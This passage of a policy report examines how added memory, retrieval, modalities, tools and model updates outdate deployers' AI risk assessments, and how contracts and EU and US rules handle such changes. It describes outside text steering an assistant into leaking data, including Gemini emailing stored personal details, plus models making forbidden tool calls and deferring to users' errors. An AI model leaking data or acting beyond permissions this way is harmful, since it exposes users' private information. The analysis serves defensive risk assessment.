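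Another cause is what memory systems leave out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the company Writer generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then gave five models either the full transcript or notes made by one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly on its own switched to the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 5.7% of cases with the transcript and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, the system with the largest effect. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

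Mem0 added only about 47 tokens (word fragments) per moral question. Its notes tended to include the user's claim but omit the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate fell from 42% to 7%. When the user had been right, memory helped, and models that had been wrong on their own switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases. This fits the argument of *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) that deference to users is one instance of a general tendency to revise answers in light of new context. A supplier that suppresses this deference may therefore also make memory less useful.

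Stored memories can also influence answers they should not affect. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with sets of 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In the median model, memories inappropriately influenced answers on unrelated topics in 53% of one set of test cases and produced undue agreement in 97% of another. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failure, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three attempts went wrong, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a tenant will encounter these failures.

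Filtering out irrelevant memories can reduce leakage, but it can also stop a model from using helpful ones. With the strictest filter Pulipaka and colleagues tried, average leakage across topics fell from 50% to zero, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Evidence on this kind of leakage is still limited, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) found only two benchmarks that test it directly.

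Memory may also affect some groups more than others. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that stored user profiles changed how models interpreted emotional situations and what advice they gave, with biases between demographic groups. A deployer that tested its assistant for bias only before memory was added would have missed these effects.

The studies above tested models with memories supplied by researchers. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memory of actual products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika) in June and July 2026. They set up accounts for two invented people with 83 personal attributes and mentioned these in conversation without asking the products to remember anything. ChatGPT stored 81% of the attributes, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. The pages where users can view their memories showed far fewer, and none in Gemini and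 Copilot.

Deletion worked better with some assistants than others. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything, direct questions still drew out personal details in 27% of attempts with ChatGPT and 24% with Copilot, compared with 0.6% with Claude and none with Gemini. Copilot's rate had been 25% before deletion, so either deletion did almost nothing or some of the correct answers were guesses, although the researchers chose unusual details to make guessing harder. A deployer that relies on users being able to see and delete what an assistant knows about them should test that they can before documenting it.

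### Images and speech

The evidence that a new modality makes a model more dangerous is weaker. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models that accept images and found that refusal depended mainly on the text of the request. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests, with or without an image and whatever the image was. Among the exceptions, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 91% to 77%, while any image, even a blank one, raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 86% to between 88% and 99%.

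Speech also shows no consistent pattern. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi4 gave more toxic responses to spoken prompts than to the same prompts in writing, while Alibaba's Qwen2 did the reverse. The differences were modest, and two research models are a poor guide to a voice product that can operate a computer, such as the one OpenAI released in July.

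Image generation raises a separate problem because a safeguard may depend on particular words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained models to refuse to draw feet, as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. The models usually refused when the prompt said "feet", but almost never when it used an unusual expression for them. A model can also produce fewer harmful images by being less useful. In *UniSAFE* (2026), GPT-5 produced fewer harmful results than Gemini 2.5 mostly because it refused more often.

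For most deployers, a new modality is more likely to make an existing assessment wrong about what data the system receives than about whether the model gives harmful answers. A tenant who photographs damp in a bedroom may also send the landlord a picture of a sleeping child or a prescription on the bedside table. The existing assessment can miss this even if the model behaves as it did before.

### Capabilities in combination

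Reviewing features one at a time can miss risks that arise only when the features work together. The most important case is a system that has access to private data, reads text written by outsiders and has a way to send information out. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot always tell them apart, so outside text can influence what the model does.

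Once an assistant holds private data, reads outside text and can send messages, someone with no access to the organisation's systems may be able to get data out of them. If it holds no private data, it has little to disclose. An assistant that never reads outside text may still disclose private data by mistake, but no stranger can steer it. A mailbox alone provides all three conditions, since old messages are private, anyone can send a new one, and replies leave the organisation.

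Jarin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Gemini, which had access to memory and could send email. In 31.9% of attempts, it disclosed stored details that had not appeared in the conversation to an outside recipient. Across the test, it sent 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including health information and immigration status. This proof of concept covered one product and reported a single rate for the whole combination, so it does not show how much each part contributed. Research on such combinations is scarce. Pulipaka and colleagues, for instance, left tools out of their memory tests.

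The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of features. A product with four capabilities has six pairs to consider, and a fifth capability adds four more. An administrator might reasonably approve memory in spring and web search in summer, then approve mailbox access in autumn without reconsidering either. Requiring a person to approve anything the assistant sends reduces the danger, because that person can stop the data before it reaches the recipient.

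### New versions of a model

Concern about models changing over time goes back at least to 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on some tasks. Researchers also argued that year that tools, better prompting and similar additions could greatly improve a finished model without retraining. The models studied in 2023 are now obsolete, and more recent comparisons show both improvements and declines.

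Newer models are sometimes safer. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o let memories leak across topics in 13% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2. Undue agreement fell from 88% to 59%. GPT-5.2 was also less likely to leave a helpful memory unused, so it did not improve by ignoring memory.

A newer version of a model can also be less safe. An and colleagues found that, when given no documents, Mistral's 7B model gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of harmful questions in version 0.2 and 20.5% in version 0.3. Giving version 0.2 harmless documents raised its rate to 19.9%. A routine-looking version change thus increased unsafe answers about as much as a new capability did.

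A model can also be safe with one capability and not with another. Of the 18 models in *PersistBench*, GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of both leakage across topics and undue agreement. Yet under ordinary instructions it avoided forbidden tool calls in fewer than a third of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, and it readily adopted users' moral errors when Bensal and colleagues gave it Mem0's notes. A supplier may be right that its new model is safer on average, but a deployer can infer little from that about the feature it uses. Further training can also weaken a model in areas nobody tested. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless training, such as training for helpfulness, can leave a model worse at judging which stored details are appropriate to share.

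These comparisons used separately named models, which researchers could choose between. Facchini's test, described earlier, compared the same model identifier a year apart. This is closer to what a deployer experiences when its supplier replaces a model without changing its name.

### Which expansions put an assessment out of date

Nobody appears to have counted how often new features make deployers' assessments wrong, but the experiments support a rough ordering. Permission to act is probably the feature that does this most often. Someone assessing a text assistant had no reason to consider what would happen if it sent a message or changed a record, and a model's refusals in chat do not reliably predict how it will behave when it can call tools.

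Memory changes the risk almost as much. It makes existing statements about data storage untrue, and an old remark can alter later answers without the user knowing. Newer models may handle memory better, but the results vary too much for a deployer to assume that its own product does.

How much retrieval changes the risk depends on what the product can retrieve. Connecting the repairs assistant to records of rent arrears or tenants' medical needs would almost always put the old assessment out of date, but connecting it to a public guide on boiler faults probably would not, especially if tenants ask ordinary questions. Adding voice or images usually requires a new account of what data the product receives and from whom, but earlier findings about harmful answers may well still hold.

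Offering the same function in another place, such as a drafting sidebar in a word processor, rarely changes the risk, provided that it reaches no new data and cannot act on its own. A new model that does the same job also leaves most of the written description in the assessment accurate, but any test results apply only to the version that was tested.

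## How does a deployer learn of a change, and can it refuse?

A deployer can revisit an assessment only if it knows the product has changed. It may learn this from documents that providers are legally required to write, from the supplier's announcements, or from its own tests. Refusing the change is harder, because few customers have a legal right to do so and most depend on whatever settings and contract terms the supplier offers.

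### What the EU AI Act makes providers tell others

Deployers of high-risk systems get the most information. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, capabilities, limits and accuracy, and the human oversight it needs. The instructions must also describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the conformity assessment, and the maintenance the system will need, including software updates. A hospital could therefore learn in advance that a vendor plans to recalibrate its surgical risk score.

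Article 13 sets no deadline for sending existing customers new instructions after an unplanned change. The instructions must be complete and correct, so a provider that added speech input without revising them would arguably break the rule, but the deployer might have to notice the omission first. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and, where applicable, inform deployers. A new function that complies with the Act would not trigger this duty. Both articles belong to the postponed high-risk rules, so neither applies yet.

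Article 53, on general-purpose models, already applies. The provider of such a model must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must list the kinds of input and output the model handles, so if a model gains image input, the provider should record that. Article 53 largely exempts open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

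In the repairs assistant example, this documentation goes to the software firm that built the product. The housing association only uses the finished system, so Article 53 gives it no right to the documentation. The bank that builds an assistant on a licensed model is entitled to the documentation as that system's provider. But the bank would learn only about the model. If a software firm adds memory or a mailbox connection without changing the model, the model's developer has nothing new to document.

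Schnurr, whose paper had industry support, finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies in the supply chain notify each other of modifications. A company that modifies another's high-risk system may become its provider and have to register it in an EU database, yet it appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider. The original provider must cooperate with the new one, but the Act does not specify which documents or how much technical access this requires. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give, but an ordinary deployer is not a party to that agreement.

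The paper's backers would benefit from light duties, but anyone can check this finding against the text of the Act. Schnurr also points out that a provider with many customers may be unable to see how each of them uses its system. That is a fair reason not to expect providers to detect every downstream modification, but a much weaker reason for them not to announce their own changes, since a provider knows what it has changed and usually knows who its customers are.

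### Release notes as notice

For an ordinary workplace assistant, then, the deployer mostly relies on what the supplier chooses to publish. Microsoft's release notes for Microsoft 365 Copilot are more detailed than most, but they list functions only after they become generally available. The entry dated 4 November 2026 covers updates released between 28 October and 3 November, so even someone who reads it that day may be learning about functions that colleagues have already used for a week. Microsoft announces some changes earlier in its Message Center, as it did with Claude.

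They are also very long, at about 120,000 words, though that count may include some entries several times because the page has a separate tab for each platform. Keeping up each week is manageable, but the length is a bigger problem for a deployer that assessed Copilot in March and wants to know in November what has changed.

The layout suits people who want to use the new functions. A typical entry explains what changed and why, suggests something to try, and describes the "business impact" and "personal impact". A risk assessor needs to know what data the function can reach, whether it is on by default and how to turn it off, but there is no regular heading for these facts. The same week's notes include the SharePoint list agent and a link that takes Excel users to the cells Copilot has edited. The format does not distinguish the two, although the agent deserves much more scrutiny.

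One item in that entry, a report Microsoft added for administrators, could help deployers more than the notes do. It shows which agents people in the organisation are using and who published each one, and it includes staff without a Copilot licence. If the report shows that forty people are using an agent nobody has assessed, the administrator knows which agent to ask about. However, the report covers only agents, and only after people have started to use them.

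Some users may encounter a change before the provider announces it. Schnurr describes providers testing a new version inside a product already on the market by sending randomly selected users to it and comparing the results, sometimes after asking users to opt in. Providers also give private previews to selected organisations. A large customer may therefore hear about a function months before its release, while a small one may not learn of it until after an employee has started using it.

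### Keeping the same version, and for how long

A deployer that uses a model through the supplier's API can often pin a dated version. Its test results then stay relevant for longer, but only until the supplier switches that version off.

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` on 30 November and recommended `claude-sonnet-5-5` as a replacement. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) counts this as 61 days' notice. Going by the date in its name, the version had lasted 14 months. A deployer that pinned it on the first day and tested it thoroughly would still have had to repeat those tests within about two months of the notice.

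Pinning is still worth having because it sets a date for a change that might otherwise arrive unannounced. Zava objects that a customer can't tell from a retirement date whether the successor can do the customer's work. To find out, the customer needs a set of test cases and a period when both versions are running. The tools for running those tests can also be shut down. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its Evals dashboard and programming interface, which developers use to test models, for the same 30 November. A team that used OpenAI's tools to check Anthropic's models would have had to replace both at once.

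The buyer of a finished product usually cannot pin the model version. The housing association could ask its software firm whether it pins the model and will pass on retirement notices, but it would be relying on the firm to do both.

### Testing for a change nobody announced

A language model can answer the same question differently even when nobody has altered it, so one unexpected reply is weak evidence of a change. A deployer that suspects an unannounced change has to compare many answers from before the suspected change with many from after it.

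Suppose the housing association's assistant labels each repair as urgent or routine. In March a member of staff sends it the same message about a dripping kitchen ceiling 200 times, and it answers "urgent" 180 times, or 90%. In June it does so 164 times out of 200, or 82%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, one pools the two samples, which gives 344 out of 400, or 86%, and calculates the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two samples this large:

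√(0.86 × 0.14 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.035

The observed gap of 0.08 is about 2.3 times this. If the assistant had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear only about 2% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold for treating a difference as real, so the housing association should conclude that something has changed.

That convention fixes the rate of false alarms at 5%, but the rate of missed changes depends on the sample size. If the true rates are 90% and 82%, a test with 200 answers from each date will miss the difference about 36% of the time. With 500 answers from each date, it will miss the difference about 5% of the time.

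Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A customer that runs the test every week should expect two or three a year even if the product never changes. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would reduce the chance of any false alarm during the year to about 5%, but with 200 answers each time, the test would then detect the drop from 90% to 82% only about 16% of the time. The only ways around this trade-off are to collect more answers or to test less often.

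Researchers have developed tests that compare whole texts, so that the customer does not need to guess which feature of the answers might change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The idea is to measure how similar answers are to others from the same batch, then how similar they are to answers from the other batch:

MMD² = (average similarity within batch A) + (average similarity within batch B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

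If both batches come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To see how far chance alone could move it from zero, the tester shuffles the answers between the batches many times and recalculates. Even with a crude measure of similarity, which checks whether two texts match position by position, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the alterations the researchers tried, using an average of ten answers per prompt. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published.

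That comparison was possible because Meta publishes its models' parameters. A customer of a closed model has to compare new answers with ones it saved before the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that can detect a single step of additional training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It needs only one word fragment of output per request because it uses the probabilities reported alongside the text, but many suppliers do not report them.

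The statistical test can show that answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. With enough data, it will also flag changes that no tenant would notice. Simply counting "urgent" labels may be more useful to a housing association, because the count measures something the association already cares about.

All of these tests can miss a capability expansion. If the supplier connects the assistant to a mailbox, its answers about dripping ceilings may not change. To detect an expansion, a deployer has to try the things it recorded as impossible in its assessment. Staff could mention an invented fact in one session and ask about it in the next, attach a photograph, or ask the assistant to send a message to a test address. These checks take an hour and need no statistics. They are also easier to run than the other tests in a finished product, where the customer may have no practical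 or permitted way to submit hundreds of automated requests.

### What the contract lets the supplier change

Standard business terms generally let a supplier improve its service without asking each customer. In 2025, Google's general cloud terms allowed it to make commercially reasonable updates. Google promised to tell customers about a material change that materially affected their use, but only if they had subscribed to such notices. Microsoft's terms for online services gave it similar freedom to make updates.

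Both companies promised about 12 months' notice before removing an important function or ending a service, with exceptions such as security problems or, in Google's case, a similar replacement. Neither made an equivalent promise about adding a function. This is understandable, because business customers have traditionally worried about losing software they depend on, but it leaves out customers whose problem is that the software can now do more.

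Microsoft's data protection terms came closest to a right of refusal. Microsoft promised that customers could decline a new feature without losing existing functions if the feature came with materially worse data protection terms. The promise did not cover a feature added under the existing terms, even one that could read every employee's mailbox.

In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally provided 30 days' notice of material changes to the contract. This notice helps a deployer if a supplier wants to keep data for longer, but a product can gain speech or browser control without a change to the contract.

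Suppliers often revise their terms, and large customers negotiate their own versions, so a deployer's rights depend on the terms attached to its own order. Under the most common terms, a deployer that objects to a change can stop using the product, and perhaps decline to renew, though it will rarely want to. It usually cannot insist on keeping the product it assessed. It can refuse a particular change only where the administrator's settings allow it, and the supplier decides which settings exist.

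### Objecting to a new subprocessor

European data protection law gives customers a right that does not depend on the supplier's goodwill. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. In the running example, the housing association is the controller and its software firm is a processor. If the firm sends tenants' messages to a model developer, the developer is normally a subprocessor.

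Article 28 of the GDPR forbids a processor to bring in another processor without the controller's written authorisation. The controller can approve each one separately or give general authorisation in advance. Most standard contracts for online services use general authorisation. Under general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about any intended addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, expects the processor to actively draw the controller's attention to the change rather than just update a list on a website. The UK GDPR contains the same rule.

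The GDPR does not specify what happens after a customer objects to a new subprocessor. Contracts usually let the customer end the service, as Google's data processing terms did in 2025. A council that objects to one new subprocessor may therefore have no remedy except to give up its whole office suite. Microsoft gave customers a better option with Claude in Copilot, because an administrator could switch off the new subprocessor's models and keep the rest of the product.

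This right applies only when a new company will handle data. It applied when Microsoft added Anthropic as a subprocessor, but it would not apply if an existing supplier added memory or let its assistant send email without involving a new company. A deployer that relies on subprocessor notices to learn of new capabilities will miss many of the most significant ones.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

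The US federal government buys enough software to write its own terms, so its recent attempts to control such changes show how much even a powerful customer can get. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to federal agencies, published M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI. It called for suppliers to tell agencies about new AI features and get their acceptance before adding them.

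In April 2025, OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). Under it, agencies "should consider, where relevant" requiring suppliers to notify them before integrating new AI enhancements, features or components. The passage on new features does not mention acceptance. Agencies should also make sure before a feature's release that it will meet OMB's rules on the use of AI. This gives them a reason to hold a feature back but no explicit contractual power to do so.

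It is somewhat unclear how strong the notice requirement is. It appears in a list of subjects that agencies "must" address in their contracts where applicable, but under the item's own wording, agencies need only consider it. The item also begins "As required by Section 3(g)", but that section concerns a shared collection of good purchasing practices and does not require such notice. An agency that left the term out could reasonably argue that it had considered including it.

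Vought's memorandum is stricter about testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. Suppliers must provide the necessary access and time, unless the agency allows them to run the tests themselves under close supervision. Agencies must use their own data for independent evaluations, and suppliers should not have access to it. The memorandum also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the supplier return to the previous version if the new one fails. Requiring a return to the previous version is close to a right of refusal, but it depends on poor performance, so an agency could not use it to reject a new function that works well.

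These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. They do not cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them. An agency decides whether a product is exempt by considering whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but one used mainly for its AI probably would not. An agency could therefore buy an exempt product that gains a drafting assistant a year later, under a contract that does not mention new AI features.

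The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, has gone further with contract clause 552.239-7001. In March 2026 it published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for contracts to supply AI capabilities. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the draft would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or materially changing an AI service provider. It would also have given agencies access to a successor model for at least 30 days before the old one ended, or 15 days for a minor version.

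In June, GSA published a second draft of the clause and invited comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It issued the final text at the end of September, and the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its ordinary regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contracting officers, who manage purchases, can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

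The final clause covers products that M-25-22 may leave out. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agentic systems and document or productivity tools among them, if a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including terms a user accepts by clicking. GSA planned to start including it on 6 November in its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts from which agencies can buy.

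A contractor has seven calendar days to notify the government of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate or useful. A new function that has none of these effects may not require a notice. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects it found, according to Zava. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the change may already be live by then. Neither Zava nor Will includes the March draft's 30-day advance notice among the final terms.

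The evaluation period remains, but the commitment to provide it is weaker. Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to provide the successor alongside it for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company controls the retirement, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava sensibly concludes that an intermediary does not gain control over a model's retirement date when a customer buys through it.

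Two other terms give the government more leverage. It can run its own automated tests on the system as its employees use it, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the means. The government can also suspend its use of the model at any time. Will notes that the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. An agency that dislikes a new function can therefore stop using the product immediately, but even the US government has not secured a general right to keep the version it approved.

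### What a small customer can obtain

A housing association cannot negotiate with Microsoft or OpenAI as GSA can. When it uses a large supplier's standard product, its realistic protections are the settings. An administrator can explicitly turn off unwanted functions, subscribe to every available notice, and send those notices to a shared mailbox that whoever wrote the risk assessment also reads. This takes little effort and addresses the most likely failure, in which the supplier announces a change but nobody who understands its importance sees the message.

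The association has more influence over the smaller firm that built its repairs assistant, which may agree to terms that a much larger supplier would not discuss. The most valuable term would be a promise to give written notice before adding a modality, memory, a tool or greater freedom to act, and to leave each one off until the association accepts it. This resembles what M-24-18 called for, and it is easy for a supplier that already has a switch for each function. The firm could also promise to forward retirement notices from the model's developer within a few days, but it cannot honestly promise that the model will remain available.

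Zava recommends borrowing the structure of the GSA clause when a contract comes up for renewal, and checking during a trial that each promised right works. If the supplier offers 30 days with a successor model, the customer should ask when the period starts and how its staff will reach the new version while the old one is still running. Zava also warns that an evaluation period is useless to a customer that has no tests to run. A small organisation could reasonably start with thirty real questions with agreed answers and a few checks for functions the product should not have.

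Small public bodies may get better terms by buying together. GSA's terms override a supplier's click-through agreement for every agency, large or small, whose contract includes the clause. A purchasing consortium of councils or housing associations could ask for the same kind of notice and default settings for all its members. Without such a group, a customer has the most influence just before it signs or renews, because the supplier could still lose the sale.

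## When does a new capability change a system's class under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, not its capabilities, so adding speech or memory does not by itself make a product high-risk. The class changes if the new capability gives the system a new purpose, or if the system starts to do something the Act bans. Apart from the bans, the relevant rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, but contracts signed now may still be running then.

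### Purpose and the general-purpose assistant

Classification is fairly simple for a narrow product. If the software firm adds speech to the repairs assistant but still sells it for answering questions about repairs, its purpose is still not on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and its class stays the same.

General-purpose products are harder to classify because a supplier may sell one assistant for drafting, research, scheduling and other office work. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. The system is then high-risk. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable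 given what the system can do.

A new capability can make a high-risk use feasible. Suppose a company licenses a chat assistant that accepts only short typed messages. A personnel officer could paste in one CV, but ranking 200 applicants that way would be impractical. Then the supplier adds file uploads and a link to the company's recruitment software. The officer can now rank all 200 with one request, and the supplier could easily foresee that someone will do this. If the sales materials still recommend the assistant for any office task, the same wording now covers a feasible high-risk use.

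Under the draft, excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. Launch material counts too, so a promotional video that shows a new agent shortlisting candidates could undo a long-standing exclusion.

The draft arguably goes beyond the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends and treats foreseeable misuse separately. The Commission repeats that distinction in paragraph 10, but in paragraph 12 it includes foreseeable uses in the intended purpose. A provider could fairly object that failing to exclude a use is not the same as intending it. The Commission could reply that a company intends every use if it advertises its product for everything. Read literally, paragraph 12 would make many workplace assistants high-risk even before they gained a new function.

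The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In December 2025, the Commission also said it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Those guidelines, and the guidance on substantial modification that Schnurr expected from the Commission's AI Office, also appear not to have been issued yet.

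### Two other ways a capability can matter

A system with a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. A tool that sorts job applications into folders by vacancy might qualify. But a system cannot use the exception if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. If the sorting tool gained memory and began to build a profile of each applicant over several applications, its provider would probably lose the exception, even though the tool's purpose had not changed.

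The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, can require corrections if it disagrees.

Giving an AI system more freedom to act can change its class if it is part of a regulated product such as a lift. Such a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. In July 2026, the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The definition now excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance, but still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that reminds a building manager to book a lift's annual service would normally fall outside the definition.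 If an update let it restart a stalled lift without human approval, a malfunction could injure a passenger, and the assistant could become high-risk.

### What counts as a substantial modification

For a system that is already high-risk, the main question is whether a change is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change qualifies only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

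A substantial modification makes the system legally new and requires a new conformity assessment. That assessment may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not retest parts of the product that the change did not affect.

A new capability can affect compliance even if the system's purpose stays the same. Schnurr gives the example of functions that let a system use outside tools and operate more autonomously. To help companies judge such cases, Schnurr sorts changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organisation's arrangements for oversight and responsibility. New modalities belong to the model layer, and tools, data sources and revised system prompts to the system layer.

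Letting a system act without approval, even if it looks like a minor change of settings, changes human oversight, which is one of the Act's requirements. For a high-risk system, greater freedom to act is therefore probably the expansion most likely to affect compliance directly. Schnurr's examples do not include memory, though it would fit most naturally in the system layer.

Article 3(23) does not require the change to make the system worse. Even an update that improves accuracy "affects" compliance in the ordinary sense of the word. The Blue Guide is more practical because its test is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Schnurr recommends building on the guide.

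Schnurr also recommends learning from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under that guidance, a company considers whether an update enables new kinds of attack or makes known ones more likely. By that standard, connecting a hiring tool to a mailbox would suggest a substantial modification even if the tool's rankings stayed the same, because strangers could then send it text that changes its behavior.

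### Changes the provider planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A recital that the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A hiring tool that adjusts its scores in response to recruiters' feedback, within limits the vendor has tested, could qualify.

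The exception covers changes that come from a system's own learning, not functions its vendor adds later. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts the accumulation of memory as a form of "adaptiveness after deployment", a phrase in the Act's definition of an AI system. If a vendor assessed a tool that already had memory, changes in its answers as the memory fills up might fall within the exception. If the vendor assessed the tool without memory, adding memory later is a separate change that the vendor did not determine in advance.

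A provider can also plan for additions, because Article 3(23) excludes any change foreseen in the initial assessment from its definition of "substantial modification", whether or not the system learns. Schnurr notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. A provider could assess video analysis at the start, release it a year later and avoid a second assessment. Merely reserving the right to add features should not have the same effect, since it does not show that the features meet the requirements.

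### Whether the vendor or the deployer made the change

According to the European Commission's website, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1) if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. All three are actions by the deployer, so if the vendor makes the change, the vendor remains the provider and must handle any new assessment.

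| Who acts | What they do | Who is the provider afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Substantially modifies its high-risk system | The vendor, which needs a new conformity assessment |
| Vendor | Starts to market an ordinary system for a high-risk use | The vendor, which needs a first conformity assessment |
| Deployer | Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The deployer |
| Deployer | Adopts an ordinary system for a high-risk use that the vendor excluded | The deployer |
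| Deployer | Puts its own name on a high-risk system | The deployer, though a contract may allocate the duties differently |

It is hard to say whether the vendor or the deployer has modified a system when a new function is on by default. If an administrator ignores a notice and the function goes live, the deployer has not clearly "made" a modification. If the administrator reads the notice and turns the function on, the deployer has acted, but only by choosing an option the vendor built. The most sensible reading is that the vendor is responsible for the functions it supplies and the deployer for the purposes it uses them for. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 may settle the question.

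The supplier's exclusions also affect who is responsible, because the rule about changing a system's purpose applies only if the system was not already classified as high-risk. A company might use a general assistant to screen job applicants. If the supplier sells the assistant for every use, and the Commission's draft therefore classifies it as high-risk, the company is using it as intended. The company remains a deployer and the supplier is the provider. If the supplier has consistently excluded recruitment, the company changes the assistant's purpose and takes on the provider's obligations.

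When a deployer becomes a provider, the original provider has a duty to help it. Schnurr found a gap in this duty, which the Omnibus partly filled. The European Parliament and Council specified that the help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. They also made failure to help a breach that can lead to a fine.

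None of this applies if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignored such an exclusion might have to carry out a conformity assessment on a product whose technical documents it has no right to see. A deployer should therefore check which uses the provider has excluded before enabling a new function for staff who handle recruitment, university admissions or credit.

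### A hiring tool that gains video analysis

Schnurr's retailer extends a hiring tool to promotions and video analysis. The vendor had assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. It never trained or validated the tool on the performance reviews and attendance records that the retailer now feeds it.

Schnurr concludes that these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider. The move to promotions would probably be enough by itself, because Schnurr thinks one can assume that a shift from one listed high-risk use to another is substantial.

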